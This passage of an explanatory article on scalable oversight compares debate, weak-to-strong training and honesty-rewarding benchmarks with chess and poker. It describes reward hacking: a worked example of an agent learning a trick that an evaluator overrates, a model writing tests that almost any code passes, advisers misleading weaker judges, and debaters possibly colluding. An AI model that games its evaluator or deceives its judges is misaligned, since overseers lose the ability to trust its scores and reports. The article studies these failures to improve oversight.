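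These percentages come from games, and real oversight could go better or worse. Pretending to escape in a story is much easier than escaping. The hidden flaws in the programs were often obvious to people, whereas real attacks can spread across many files. The Debate figure may also overstate the judge's skill, since a judge choosing between two sides could be right half the time by guessing. The researchers also assumed that the debaters would oppose each other, although advanced agents might cooperate to deceive the judge.

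### Learning from a weaker teacher

Developers also use evaluators' verdicts to train the agent. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained large language models on labels from smaller ones and found that the student could outperform its teacher. They called this weak-to-strong generalization. Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. These are the average results:

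| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Large student before training | 75.1% |
| Small teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The student finished 3.3 points ahead of its teacher, but the teacher was weaker only in size. It had already trained on the task and was more accurate than the student at the start. The result is therefore less reassuring for a person supervising an agent that is already better at the job.

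The student gained more on tasks where its mistakes differed from the teacher's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy. A teacher with different strengths can supply knowledge the student lacks, and the student can ignore random mistakes in the labels because they have no pattern to learn. Goel and colleagues point to similar work in chess, where models trained on human games outplayed the people they had learned from. This presumably works because different players make different mistakes.

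Errors in a teacher's labels are harder for a student model to ignore when they follow a pattern. Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the teacher got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right. A student trained on the teacher's labels answered only 71.9 percent of these correctly. Some of the shortfall could be ordinary variation between training runs, but the result suggests that the student avoided most of the teacher's errors and learned some of them.

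In Anthropic's more recent *automated alignment researchers*, language models do research on supervising a stronger model with a weaker one, to test whether AI can help with this problem.

### Training against the evaluator

Learning from fixed labels is a fairly mild test of an evaluator. The evaluator's errors are riskier when an agent tries different behaviors and training reinforces whichever scores best, because an error that hardly affects a measurement can then determine what the agent learns.

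Suppose an agent normally does a task properly, for a result worth 0.80, and the evaluator scores it correctly. Once in 1,000 attempts it happens to use a trick that is worth only 0.10 but that the evaluator scores at 0.95. As a measuring tool, the evaluator is excellent, because the trick inflates the agent's average score by less than 0.001. But if each round of training doubles the odds of the higher-scoring behavior, this is what happens:

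| Rounds of training | Attempts using the trick | Evaluator's average score | True average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 51% | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The evaluator records steady improvement. Testing it before training on a few hundred typical attempts would probably have missed the trick. Farquhar and colleagues saw this pattern in a programming experiment, where the model learned to write tests that almost any code would pass.

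An evaluator can be very accurate and still give the agent no reason to be honest. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge who believes whatever the agent says. This judge would usually be right, because current models usually tell the truth, but a lie would earn the agent the same score.

They therefore measure the difference between an agent's score when it argues for the true answer and its score when it argues for the false one. If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 = 0.29 in favor of honesty. For the judge who believes everything, the difference is zero.

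In a small experiment with 100 school math questions, stronger models were told to argue for right or wrong answers before a weaker judge, GPT-4o mini. Debate between two models rewarded honesty most. Honesty had a smaller advantage when the judge could question a single adviser than when the judge answered alone and rewarded agents for agreeing with its answer. Questioning the adviser seems to have made the judge easier to manipulate. The experiment didn't involve training agents on these scores, so it measures how much each method would reward honest arguments from existing models. Agents trained on the scores might learn to lie more effectively.

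Recchia and colleagues describe a related result by Khan and colleagues, in which a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, so their accuracy fell as the advisers improved. The only evidence so far on GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model than the one in the physics test, is one writer's impression. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

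### Which conditions carry over

Chess and poker each meet some of the conditions that let a weak evaluator judge a stronger agent. The table compares them with AI oversight.

| Condition | Chess | Poker | AI oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known probabilities | No. Nobody knows the odds of an opponent's blunder. | Yes for the cards, and for a program's choices if it reports its probabilities truthfully. | Rarely, except in games and some simulations. |
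| Independent errors | Partly. Engines share mistakes with one another and may share a player's style. | Not needed for luck correction, but needed when a weaker reference scores decisions. | Doubtful. AI judges favor similar models, and people may defer to the agent. |
| Many decisions | Yes, often thousands of moves per player. | Yes, often thousands of hands. | Often for software tasks, but seldom for research judgment or rare harm. |
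| No optimization against the judge | Yes for past champions, who never knew the engine. | Not needed for average scores if the luck correction is unbiased. | Yes in a one-off test, but not when the score is also the training reward. |

Poker does best because correcting for luck requires only known odds and many hands. When the odds are unknown, an AI overseer can't use this correction and has to rely on independence, which is harder to confirm.

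Tests like TASTE also need more data than it may seem. Suppose the preferences in such a test are right 87 percent of the time and their errors are independent. Distinguishing a model that picks the better proposal 70 percent of the time from one that does so 60 percent of the time would take about 350 pairs per model, if the models judge different pairs. TASTE has only 92 pairs, and collecting them took several experienced researchers and a round of discussion.

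Evaluators can check some of the conditions. They can measure how similar a judge is to an agent on questions with known answers, though the result may not hold for harder questions where nobody knows the answer. They can also investigate disagreements, as the physicists did, and recheck a random sample of cases where everybody agreed.

Developers can partly control the last condition by using one judge to train the agent and another to measure it, so that the agent cannot learn the second judge's mistakes directly. But if both judges would give the trick in the example 0.95, the second judge's scores will show the same false improvement. A separate judge helps only if its mistakes differ from the first judge's, which will be harder to arrange if the best models' mistakes continue to become more similar.
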